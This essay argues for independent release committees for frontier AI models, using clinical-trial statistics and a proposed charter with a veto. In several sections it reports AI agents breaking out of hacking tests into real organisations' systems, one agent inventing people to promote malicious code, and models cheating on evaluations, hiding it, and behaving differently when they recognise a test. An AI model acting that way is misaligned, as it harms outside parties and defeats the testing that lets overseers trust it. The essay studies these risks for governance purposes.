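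Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 has the same weakness as VIGOR, which tested Vioxx against another active drug and so couldn't show whether either was safe. GPT-5.6 is also a low standard, since it took part in the incident that made OpenAI tighten its safeguards in the summer of 2026. Astra is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's failures. A trial would be biased in the same way if the doctors in one arm reported fewer of their patients' side effects.

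For misuse, researchers can create a better control arm by randomising volunteers to work on a task with either the model or only a search engine, then having experts grade the results without knowing which each volunteer used. The tasks must be safe to set, so researchers have to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous ones.

A committee can use these methods to count common failures and compare them fairly well. For a disaster that has never happened, it has to rely on arguments about what the model can do, because there are no cases to count.

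### Whether tests resemble real use

Trial participants are often younger or healthier than the patients who later take the drug, but both groups take it for the same disease. Users of an AI model, by contrast, can ask it to do almost anything and can give it tools the testers have never seen. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that what a model can do depends on its instructions, its tools and the systems around it, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

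A test can make a model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in one test, the company's models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Testers often remove such protections to find out what a model can do.

A test can also make a model look too safe. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that letting a model use more computing power on a task changed its measured ability, so a test with a low computing limit may miss abilities that a well-funded attacker could draw out. After discovering four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested them on a hacking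 exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real. It has since added one, but it expects other gaps and calls representative testing an open research problem.

One sentence in the instructions can greatly change a model's behavior. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where the internet seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they more clearly ruled it out, it did so in 2 of 500. To predict what would happen after release, a committee would need to know both these figures and how often customers forget to include that sentence.

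A committee doesn't always need tests that resemble ordinary use. If skilled testers with good tools and no safeguards to stop them can't get a model to do something dangerous, ordinary users probably can't either. This reasoning works well for what a model can do, as long as the testers try hard enough, but less well for a model's own misbehaviour, which may depend on odd situations that nobody thought to try.

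Replaying real tasks avoids some of this, because nobody has to invent the situations. OpenAI replayed tasks from its own employees, though, and describes the results as more useful for predicting misbehaviour inside the company than among customers. Customers will also give a more capable model jobs they wouldn't have given the old one.

### Fixing a model and testing it again

Software is easier to keep unchanged than a drug. Two batches of a drug can differ slightly, but a company can keep an exact copy of the model it tested and check that the released file is identical.

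The company still changes what it builds around the model after release. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for three days. Within four weeks of releasing Astra, OpenAI had added "dots", always-on agents that run on it. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. One that never switches off may get into situations that don't come up in a test of single tasks.

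The model usually changes before release, because a company that finds a problem retrains the model and tests it again. If the company repeats this until the model passes, it recreates the problem of repeated looks in another form.

Suppose each round of tests has a 10% chance of passing an unsafe model by mistake. If the rounds are independent, the chance that the model fails five in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that it passes at least one is 41%. To keep that chance at 10%, each round can have only a 1 − 0.9^(1/5), or about 2%, chance of passing an unsafe model.

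| Rounds | Chance that an unsafe model passes at least one, at 10% per round | Chance per round that holds the total at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 27% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.0% |

The chance of a false positive grows faster with repeated tests of AI releases than with repeated looks at a trial, because the looks share data. Five independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 23% of the time, compared with 14% for five looks at a trial.

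Real rounds of testing are rarely independent. If the company repeats the same tests on a nearly unchanged model, most of the results will repeat too, and the total chance will be closer to 10% than to 41%. A 2% chance per round is strict enough either way, because the total over five rounds can't exceed 10%.

It's more worrying if an unsafe model's chance of passing rises from round to round, which can happen when the company trains the model on material that resembles the tests. Suppose the chance is 10% in the first round and rises after each failure, to 20%, 30%, 40% and then 50%. The model then has about an 85% chance of passing at least one of the five rounds.

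Retesting also makes a pass less informative. If safe models pass a round 90% of the time and unsafe ones 10%, a pass in the first round is nine times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If the committee learns only that a model passed at least one of five independent rounds, that ratio falls to about 2.4, because nearly all safe models would pass at least once, but so would 41% of unsafe ones.

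This doesn't mean a company should throw away a model that fails. The calculation covers only repairs that don't work, and a model that retraining has made safe ought to pass. It is hard to tell whether retraining has worked, and the best way to find out is with tests that had no influence on the training.

OpenAI did some of this for Astra. After training was complete, it wrote a test in which a second model refuses to allow a risky command. GPT-5.6 tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. Another new test put obstacles such as access errors in the way of office tasks. GPT-5.6 looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Once the company starts training against tests like these, they are no longer independent of the training.

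The number of rounds matters. A committee reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, would want to know how many versions OpenAI had tested between GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and how each did.

### Models that recognise tests

Researchers blind patients and doctors in a drug trial because what they know can affect the results, but the drug itself can't react to being tested. An AI model may detect signs of a test, such as company files that look invented or a colleague's messages that read as if a machine wrote them, and may then act differently.

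AISI found several signs of this in 2026. In April it reported that an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer for tests, had identified the institute by name despite its precautions. The agent also inferred who one of its human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research.

In July, AISI found that every model it had checked for cheating in hacking tests had tried to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. Most models didn't admit it when the testers asked afterwards. Cheating makes the scores harder to trust, as does a model recognising that it is being tested.

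Later that month some agents went much further and acted against real people or organisations without permission. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with real internet access, and this happened in 10 of them. Those runs included 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI couldn't be certain when the agents understood that their targets were real.

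Astra's September results raise the same doubt, since its written reasoning sometimes correctly identified mistakes in AISI's simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that nobody can get hurt, its 60 attacks in 499 runs are much weaker evidence that it would attack real targets. AISI's Robert Kirk, whom Jackson quotes, was still concerned because Astra's reasoning was uncertain and "it still attacks, including targets it stated were real."

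Recognising a test can also make a model look better than it is. Apollo found that Astra, at a high reasoning setting, wrote about being in a test in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 51%. Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness and so little time to test, low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against the model. If Astra wrote that it suspected a test in half of 3,000 clean runs, only the other 1,500 would be much evidence about real use, and the upper limit given by the rule of three would double to 1 in 500. The limit would be higher still if Astra didn't write down every suspicion.

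Anthropic has evidence that models can't reliably tell when they are being tested, so a model that misbehaves only when it believes it is in a test could still do harm in real use. In a simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was fake. But in the real incidents, Anthropic's models had also described real systems as simulated. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic thinks the model was interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue with its task.

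Researchers can partly correct for models recognising that they are being tested. When OpenAI excluded the replayed tasks in which either model had written about a possible test, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. OpenAI also showed a model pairs of real and replayed tasks and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the replay 43% of the time. The rate would be 50% if the replays were perfect, so they were fairly realistic. Neither check can detect a model that recognises a test but doesn't write that down. Somebody has to watch the model in real use to rule that out.

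### Harm before the release

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an internal hacking test and into the systems of other organisations. OpenAI never intended to release the research model mainly responsible, so a release check would not have examined it.

OpenAI had warnings before the breach. It writes that in late May one of its teams noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. In early July OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing, but within days the agents had found another way out.

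Like OpenAI's, the incidents at AISI and Anthropic happened during tests, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* mentions a similar report from Meta.

Drugs can also do harm before approval, and protecting trial participants is a large part of a monitoring committee's job. But those participants have agreed to take part in a trial that an ethics board has approved, while the people whose systems these agents entered had not agreed to anything. In this respect, the closest match for a monitoring committee would be a group that watches models during development, not one that waits for the finished product.

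*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. It recommends that companies keep records of the earlier decisions that made the release inevitable, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor.

OpenAI has moved some of its checks earlier. A model like Astra now has to pass alignment tests before employees can use it, followed by a period of restricted internal use. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is quite like a stopping boundary for harm, because staff agree on the rule beforehand and stop when they are in doubt. If the June alert had counted as severe under such a rule, the staff on call would have needed evidence to let the test continue.

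A committee of part-time outsiders couldn't approve every internal test, but it could approve rules like this one and check whether staff follow them.

The release check matters because criminals can't misuse a model that only its developer has. A release can also expand access from a few thousand employees to hundreds of millions of people. So the comparison with clinical trials mostly holds for misuse and for harms that grow with the number of users, but it fails for what a model does on its own during development.

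### Whether the company can undo a release

Whether the comparison holds depends mainly on how the company releases the model. Some companies offer a hosted model, which runs on their own servers and takes requests from customers. Others publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run it.

| | Hosted model | Downloadable weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the company withdraw it? | Yes | No, because others keep their copies |
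| Can the company watch how people use it? | Yes | No |
| Can the company improve the safeguards later? | Yes, for everyone | Only in new copies |
| Can users remove the safeguards? | With difficulty | Often, by training the model further |

OpenAI started withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o three days after launching it. A drug company can't remove a drug from patients' cupboards that quickly. Withdrawing a model prevents further harm from that model, but it doesn't return stolen data or repair a system that has already been attacked.

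A mistaken decision to release a model's weights is permanent. In October 2026, AISI studied one possible safeguard for downloadable models that work with proteins, which is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI found that filtering was effective but might not last if someone trains the model further. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision means being able to prevent it beforehand. That makes the case for a veto considerably stronger for released weights than for a hosted model.

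A company can reduce the risk of publishing a model's weights by offering the model as a hosted service first and releasing the weights some months later if nothing serious has gone wrong. Developers who believe in open models may dislike the delay, but it would give them evidence they can't get any other way before the decision becomes permanent.

A mistaken stop is easier to undo in AI than in medicine, where the sponsor often abandons the drug after its trial stops. If a committee holds back a model, the company still has the model and can test it further and release it a month later.

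That month can be expensive, and a long delay may achieve less than it seems to. AISI tested the hacking abilities of two leading Chinese downloadable models and found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a committee holds back a hosted model for a year, criminals may get similar abilities from a downloadable model, which nobody can recall. But even a few months' delay would give other organisations time to fix weaknesses before attackers can use a model to find them.

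### Staged access as a source of evidence

The strongest answer to several of these problems is to release the model in stages, where the company gives it to a small group of users, watches what happens, and gives more people access if the results are good. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, reports that OpenAI first restricted Astra to selected organisations, as it had done with GPT-5.6 at the White House's request.

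Companies mostly use staged releases to limit harm, but with small changes these could produce evidence much like a trial's. Suppose 2,000 firms apply for early access. The company randomly gives 1,000 of them the new model, and the others keep the old one for two months. An independent statistician counts serious failures in each group and reports them to the committee, which can stop the rollout if the difference crosses a boundary. The old model serves as the control arm, and the tasks are real, so there is no simulation for the new model to recognise. If the results are bad, stopping the rollout affects 1,000 customers instead of millions.

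Such a trial could collect a lot of data quickly. If each firm gives the new model 300 tasks and none goes seriously wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 serious failure in 100,000 tasks. That limit is optimistic, because tasks within a firm resemble one another. A cautious statistician might count each firm once and conclude only that fewer than 3 in 1,000 firms would have a serious failure over a similar period.

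The lottery makes the two groups comparable, but both consist of firms that applied for early access, which probably have better security and more expert staff than later customers. Criminals are unlikely to join a programme in which the company knows who they are and watches what they do, so a clean result wouldn't reveal much about misuse. Some harms also take longer than two months to appear. If a model leaves a security weakness in a customer's software, for instance, the customer may not discover it for a year.

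Staged access also requires somebody to approve the first stage. The risk of that stage is acceptable for most failures, because the company can withdraw the model before many people are affected. It isn't acceptable for a danger such as help with making a biological weapon, where a single failure could kill a great many people. The committee has to judge that kind of danger from tests of the model's abilities and safeguards before any outsider has access.

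## A charter for a release committee with a veto

A committee that can refuse a release needs its powers in writing before it has a model to judge. Trial sponsors can accept a loosely worded charter because they can ignore the committee's advice. A company that has given up the final decision will look much harder for gaps in the wording, so a release charter has to be more precise. The clauses below assume five part-time members and a small permanent staff.

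### Members, terms and pay

If a company could appoint and dismiss the people who can block its products, the veto would do little to constrain it. An outside body or the government could appoint the members, or the members could choose their own successors. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) both belong to the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 and which rules on whether posts on its platforms stay up. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, they want an oversight body to control its own membership, with fixed, staggered terms and removal only for cause. They criticise Anthropic's trust because its trustees serve one-year terms and its governing agreement isn't public. Citing the failure of OpenAI's nonprofit board, an article in Lawfare, a legal publication, similarly recommended that AI companies give their internal guardians protections like those of independent government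 agencies.

If committee members choose their own successors, the committee may fill up with people who agree with one another. It seems safer for the company to appoint two members, a scientific academy to appoint two, and those four to choose the chair. All five members serve a single four-year term. An outside arbitrator can remove a member for misconduct or long absence, but not while a decision is pending.

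The VIGOR board's chair owned stock in the sponsor. A release charter can avoid that problem by barring committee members from owning shares in any AI developer. It can also bar them from taking a job with the company for two years after they leave the committee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends such cooling-off periods for people who audit AI companies, both when they move from a company to auditing and when they move the other way. These rules keep many former employees, who know the technology best, from serving, but they can still advise the committee without voting.

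The charter also has to settle who pays the members. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that all participating companies pay into a pooled fund run by an independent body, so that no company pays its own examiners. Meta pays for the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, and in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza announced that a new payment would cover the Board's work through 2028. Meta can't take that money back, but the Board will need more after 2028, and its members know that Meta will decide whether to provide it. A release charter could require the company to keep at least three years' budget in the trust at all times. The cost would be small by the industry's standards. *AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an independent research institute, budgets about $12 million a year for some fourteen scholars. A release committee would need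 fewer scholars but more computing power.

### Access to the raw results

A company's own summary is the easiest evidence to get and to slant. Merck's choice of which deaths to count, for example, made Vioxx look safer. The charter should therefore let the committee hire a non-voting analyst from outside the product team to run the final tests and read the raw records.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four assurance levels. The first is the best of current practice. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. A committee therefore has to accept that the company might mislead it, and the charter should make a false statement by the company sufficient grounds for withholding a model.

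Companies worry that an outsider with raw access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that deeper access gives better assurance but increases this risk, and suggests clean rooms and time-limited access. Some companies already accept the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get employee-like access. Transluce's *Governance* lists a September 2026 open letter, with more than 200 signatures, that sets minimum conditions for such evaluators.

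### Criteria and retests

The committee and the company should agree on the pass marks before the final tests begin. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the measures themselves, because a company that chooses its own tends to choose ones it can pass. The Women's Health Initiative's board wrote its rules after judging hypothetical results, and a release committee could write its own after judging hypothetical test reports.

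Fixed criteria can miss a danger that nobody expected. For example, OpenAI had no test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o. The charter can therefore treat the criteria as a minimum. The committee must withhold a model that fails any of them, and it may withhold one that passes them all if it explains why in writing. Similarly, a clinical trial's results must cross a set boundary before the monitoring committee can recommend stopping early for benefit, but the committee may let the trial continue even then.

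A limit on retests stops a company from retaking the tests until it passes. The charter could allow two rounds, each with about a 5% chance of passing an unsafe model. Limiting all testing might lead the company to fix fewer problems or test in secret, so the limit should cover only the final tests, which the analyst keeps secret from the company. The company can run its own tests as often as it likes. After two failures, it would have to show that it had built a substantially different model to get two more rounds.

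### How sure the committee must be

The committee has to weigh two costs. Let p be the chance that releasing the model causes some particular harm, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of withholding the model. Releasing has an expected cost of p × L and withholding costs c, so the committee should withhold when

p × L > c, or p > c/L.

If L is 1,000 times c, the line is p = 0.001. This would be the case if a disaster would kill 100,000 people, with each life valued at $10 million, and withholding would cost $1 billion. That $1 billion has to include customers' losses as well as the company's.

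If the company is worth $100 billion, its shareholders can't lose more than that however many people die, so they would instead draw the line at p = 0.01. Even honest executives who follow their shareholders' interests would accept ten times as much risk, which is a good reason for somebody else to decide.

Here p is the chance that the harm happens at all, across every user, for as long as the model is available. A committee could easily mistake it for a failure rate per run, see one failure in 2,000 test runs, and approve the model because that is below 0.001. But if customers give the model 10 million tasks a day, it will do 3.65 billion in a year. Keeping the chance of even one disaster that year below 0.001 would require a rate below about one in 3.65 trillion tasks. By the rule of three, testers would need about 11 trillion runs without a disaster to show that.

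Most failures aren't disasters, so the members have to estimate p from a chain of judgements. For a biological weapon, they might see a 5% chance that a capable and malicious group gets past the safeguards, and a 1% chance that the model's help then turns a failed attempt into a successful one. Multiplying these gives p = 0.0005. Tests can inform each judgement, but none measures p directly.

When members' estimates differ, the committee should use the average rather than the median, because the expected loss is proportional to p. If four members say 1 in 10,000 and one says 1 in 100, the average is about 0.002, and under the rule the committee would withhold release. Because this gives a single alarmed member a lot of influence, the others should make that member explain the estimate, and then everyone should estimate again.

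The formula can also suggest false precision, since nobody can really tell 0.001 from 0.002. It is still useful because members have to state their assumptions to use it. It works badly if someone sets L at the end of humanity, because then even a tiny p rules out every release. In such cases, the members also have to ask whether withholding carries a similar risk, for instance because a less careful company gets ahead. The decision then depends on the difference between the two probabilities.

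### The value of a short delay

So far, the committee has had only two options. In practice it can also hold the model for a month, test it further and then decide. Assume that a month's delay costs a twentieth of c, and that the extra tests would catch a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 10% of the time. With L at 1,000 times c, the expected costs are:

| Option | Expected cost, as a multiple of c |
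| --- | --- |
| Release now | 1,000p |
| Withhold | 1 |
| Delay, then withhold only if the tests flag the model | 0.05 + 200p + 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) |

In the last row, 0.05 is the loss from the month's delay, 200p comes from dangerous models that the tests miss, and the other two terms come from models that the committee withholds afterwards, rightly or wrongly.

At p = 0.001, releasing and withholding each have an expected loss of 1, while delaying has an expected loss of 0.35. Delaying has the lowest expected loss whenever p is between about 1 in 5,300 and 1 in 240. The committee should therefore release a model immediately only if p is below about a fifth of the simple rule's threshold, and withhold one without further tests only if p is above about four times that threshold.

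All of the benefit of a delay comes from the tests run during it. A delay in which nobody learns anything costs money and leaves p unchanged. The charter should therefore let the committee order a delay only if it specifies a test and the result that would change its mind.

### Disagreement and deadlines

Trial committees usually aim for consensus, but a veto needs a voting rule. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to rocket launches, where controllers poll every station and a single "no-go" holds the launch. The table shows how such a rule would work with five members, using invented percentages in which each member has a 10% chance of objecting to a safe model and a 30% chance of missing a dangerous one.

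| Objections needed to withhold | Chance of stopping a safe model | Chance of releasing a dangerous one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 8% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 16% |

The calculation assumes that members make mistakes independently. They will all read the same report, so the real differences between the rules would be smaller. It seems sensible to require two objections to withhold release and one to impose a single hold of up to 14 days.

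The members may also fail to decide, for example because two are ill or they can't agree on what the evidence means. When that happened in the Women's Health Initiative's estrogen trial, the funder made the decision. If a release charter lets the company release the model when the committee is stuck, the company has a reason to send evidence late. If the charter blocks release until the committee decides, an idle committee can stop a release without explaining why. The second problem is easier to fix, so the model stays unreleased, but after 21 days substitutes named in the charter replace the members who haven't voted.

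The 21 days should start when the analyst certifies that the evidence is complete. Rosenbacke and colleagues are right that the company shouldn't set any deadline for the reviewers, but a review with no deadline won't last in this industry. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days, so a six-week review would take up more than a third of the time between releases.

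Members who lose a vote should be able to publish their reasons. FDA's advisers split ten to ten on Xigris, and doctors could learn more about the evidence from that split than from the approval. A published dissent could help people suing the company after an accident, which might make members reluctant to write one. But that risk would also give the majority a reason to answer the dissent properly. Staff who raise concerns need different treatment, because their careers depend on the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let only the supervisor know their names.

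### Override, appeal and publication

In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her experience as a member of the Oversight Board to assess what effective AI oversight would require. The title alludes to Ulysses, whose sailors tied him to the mast before he could hear the Sirens. A company that accepts a veto similarly binds itself in advance, and the veto is useless if the company can revoke it when a release looks profitable.

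The Oversight Board has made more than 200 binding decisions and over 300 non-binding recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos write that, by the Board's count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, and so has not adopted about a quarter of them. The binding decisions are only weak evidence that a company would obey a release veto, because Meta loses almost nothing by leaving one post up or taking it down.

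Committees make mistakes, as LUME-Lung 2 and EMERGE suggest, so a company that can't override its committee needs a way to contest decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the company a fast right of appeal. The appeal panel could check whether the committee followed the charter and send the decision back. It shouldn't be able to approve a model itself, or the company would soon treat the panel as the real committee. The company should also be entitled to a new decision if new evidence emerges.

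They also propose a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend. This would suit a model already on sale. For example, the committee chair could suspend the model for 72 hours before the other members meet.

Yoshino and Lemos want published, reasoned decisions and a public response from the company to each. A release committee could normally publish only a summary, because a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help criminals. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and sometimes to regulators. The public version should at least give the vote, the criteria and the number of test rounds, and note anything the committee has held back. Decisions can also move share prices, so members shouldn't trade in related companies, and the announcement should reach all investors at once. Orexigen's early publication of its trial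 results shows the risk of leaving the timing to the company.

### Legal protection and drills

Trial committee members often have no protection if the sponsor sues them, and a release committee member who blocks a product worth billions would need protection even more. The company should pay members' legal costs and give up its own right to sue them, except in cases of fraud, deliberate misconduct or a deliberate leak, because complete immunity might make members careless. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protections, known as safe harbours, for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice. They also warn against leaving a gap in which nobody is liable.

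A power that nobody has used may not work when someone needs it. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to show that a stop has been used or tested under independent observation, or to admit that it hasn't. They cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but did not use the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Twice a year, the analyst could add an invented report of a dangerous model to the committee's papers to see whether the members catch it. In a second drill, the committee would order the company to stop a minor model, and the analyst would time how long it takes until no customer can use it. Staff may recognise a drill and behave better than usual, as AI models sometimes do in tests, and a drill on a minor model can't show how executives will behave when a real stop would cost the company a lot of money.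 It can still reveal that an engineer can launch a model without the committee's approval, as Microsoft did in India. The best protection against that is a release system that requires a digital key from the analyst.

### Inside the company, under contract or with the state

The same charter would work differently depending on who holds the veto.

| | Inside the company | Outside body under contract | The state |
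| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to evidence | Easiest | Whatever the contract grants | Whatever the law requires |
| Which companies it covers | One | Those that sign | All in the country |
| Who can abolish it | The company or its owners | A company that leaves | Politicians |
| Time to set up | Weeks | Months | Probably years |

OpenAI's safety committee shows that a company can set up something close to a veto on its own. Gomez and colleagues usefully suggest adding an internal audit team that reports to the board and checks whether release gates and override controls work. But a company's owners can usually rewrite its internal rules, and those rules don't bind its competitors.

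Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to start with a contract. The supervisor they propose would work inside the company but not report to its chief executive, and could stop three things: very large training runs, releases above a stated capability level, and agents operating outside a sandbox. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may gain if companies adopt ideas like these. The New York clearing house is a good precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, it examined its member banks and could expel them. The researchers also admit that a company could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad just when the contract matters most. Insurers, cloud providers and large customers could make that harder by refusing to deal with a company that did either.

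In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-wide version, a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes his proposal and reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body to test models before release. A Lawfare podcast discussed whether the White House might set up such a regulator. FINRA can expel firms from the business because the law requires brokers to belong to it or to a similar body. Without that backing, an AI body could test models but not block their release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty to fix what they find. She made the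 same point in November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

The third option is for the state to approve models the way the FDA approves drugs. A model would stay off the market until its developer had shown that it was safe enough, and the rule would also apply to companies that would never sign a contract. Jackson, who wants governments to decide, adds that Anthropic might take advantage of any delay at OpenAI. Amodei compares AI to cars, planes and drugs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed mandatory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government power to block a model if the risks were unacceptable. The five principles of his November plan are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on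 how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace overall. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, another proposal for the United States, would place federal examiners inside the companies and set official hazard levels, but it includes no explicit power to refuse a release.

One objection to copying the FDA is that its process is slow. Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through it. Most of that time is spent on trials, which a model doesn't need, but an agency with too few experts could still take months to review each model.

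Political misuse is a more serious objection. *AI Governance* calls government bodies politically fragile and notes that the US AI Safety Institute was dismantled and repurposed. An administration could also use a veto to punish a company it disliked. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* cites the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense to argue for an independent layer between companies and the state. Amodei would limit the government's power to his four risks and add protections against favouritism. Courts would also need to be able to enforce those protections within weeks.

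Legislation doesn't seem close in the United States. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement from September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks they could pass a bill, though the White House may resist.

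An outside body under contract looks like the best first step, because it can start work without an act of Congress and no single company can abolish it. The law should require it later, especially for downloadable models, because the developers least likely to sign a contract may be the ones who release such models.

### Regulatory capture and rivals

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) notes that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Karpf objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company is winning the race whose pace he wants to govern. Amodei mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026)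 that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture.

It is reasonable to worry that a veto would favor large companies, because they can absorb the cost of a review more easily than small ones and would welcome delays to their rivals. But this is a better argument against letting companies write the rules than against having a veto. The charter can apply only to models above a high capability level, so that most small developers would never need a review, and the pooled fund can charge companies according to their size. No company's employees should help set the criteria for a rival's model.

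Companies also fear losing ground while the committee deliberates, and this belongs in the calculation of p and c. If a rival is certain to release an equally dangerous model in a month, withholding this one for a year might prevent only a twelfth of the harm, and the line would rise from p = 0.001 to p = 0.012. But the rival can make the same argument, and then both release. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the binding parts of a contract take effect only once a set number of companies have signed. That would stop the main American companies from using one another as an excuse, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A veto over single models is a much smaller step, and a month's delay would use up only part of American companies' lead.

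### An invented model goes through the charter

Plover is an invented model that its developer plans to sell as a hosted service. The committee mainly worries that it could help someone make a biological weapon. On day 1, the committee and the company agree on the test plan. The members set L at $1 trillion. The company puts the cost of withholding Plover at $4 billion, but most of that is revenue the company would earn later anyway, so they settle on $1 billion. The line is therefore p = 0.001.

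The plan has two tests. In the first, 200 volunteers with some training in biology plan a harmless laboratory procedure that needs similar skills. Half of them, chosen at random, use a version of Plover that never refuses, and the others use a search engine. If the Plover group does significantly better, the model must pass the second test. In that test, ten outside specialists have ten days to get past the model's safeguards. The model fails if anyone finds a method that produces usable answers to more than three of ten secret questions.

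On day 21, the company freezes the model and the analyst records its digital fingerprint. By day 40 the results are in. In the Plover group, 41 of 100 volunteers succeeded, compared with 22 of 100 using the search engine, a difference of 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6 to 32). The safeguards therefore have to hold, but they failed on the fourth day, when a specialist got usable answers to seven of the ten questions.

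The company builds a better filter and uses its second and last round, with new specialists and questions. This time the best method yields two answers, and Plover passes on day 65. The analyst certifies the evidence, and the 21-day period begins.

Before discussing p, the members write down their estimates of it. Two say 0.0002, two say 0.0003, and the fifth, who has studied how terrorist groups recruit scientists, says 0.003. Nobody changes their estimate after the discussion. The average is 0.0008, so under the simple rule the committee would release. But on the same assumptions as before, releasing now has an expected cost of $800 million, while delaying a month for further tests has an expected cost of about $310 million. On day 70 the committee orders a 30-day delay and a test in which 300 security researchers will try to get past the safeguards for a cash prize. The limit is still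 three answers out of ten.

The chief executive is furious because a rival plans to launch in two weeks, and she appeals. The panel dismisses the appeal within five days because the charter allows one delay of this length for a specified test. The rival launches on time, and some of the company's customers leave.

By day 100, the best of the 300 researchers has managed three answers, just within the limit. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models, this result reduces p from 0.0008 to about 0.00018, or 1 in 5,600. The expected cost of releasing Plover is now about $180 million. Another month's delay would cost slightly more than that, so waiting would not be worthwhile even if that month's tests were just as informative.

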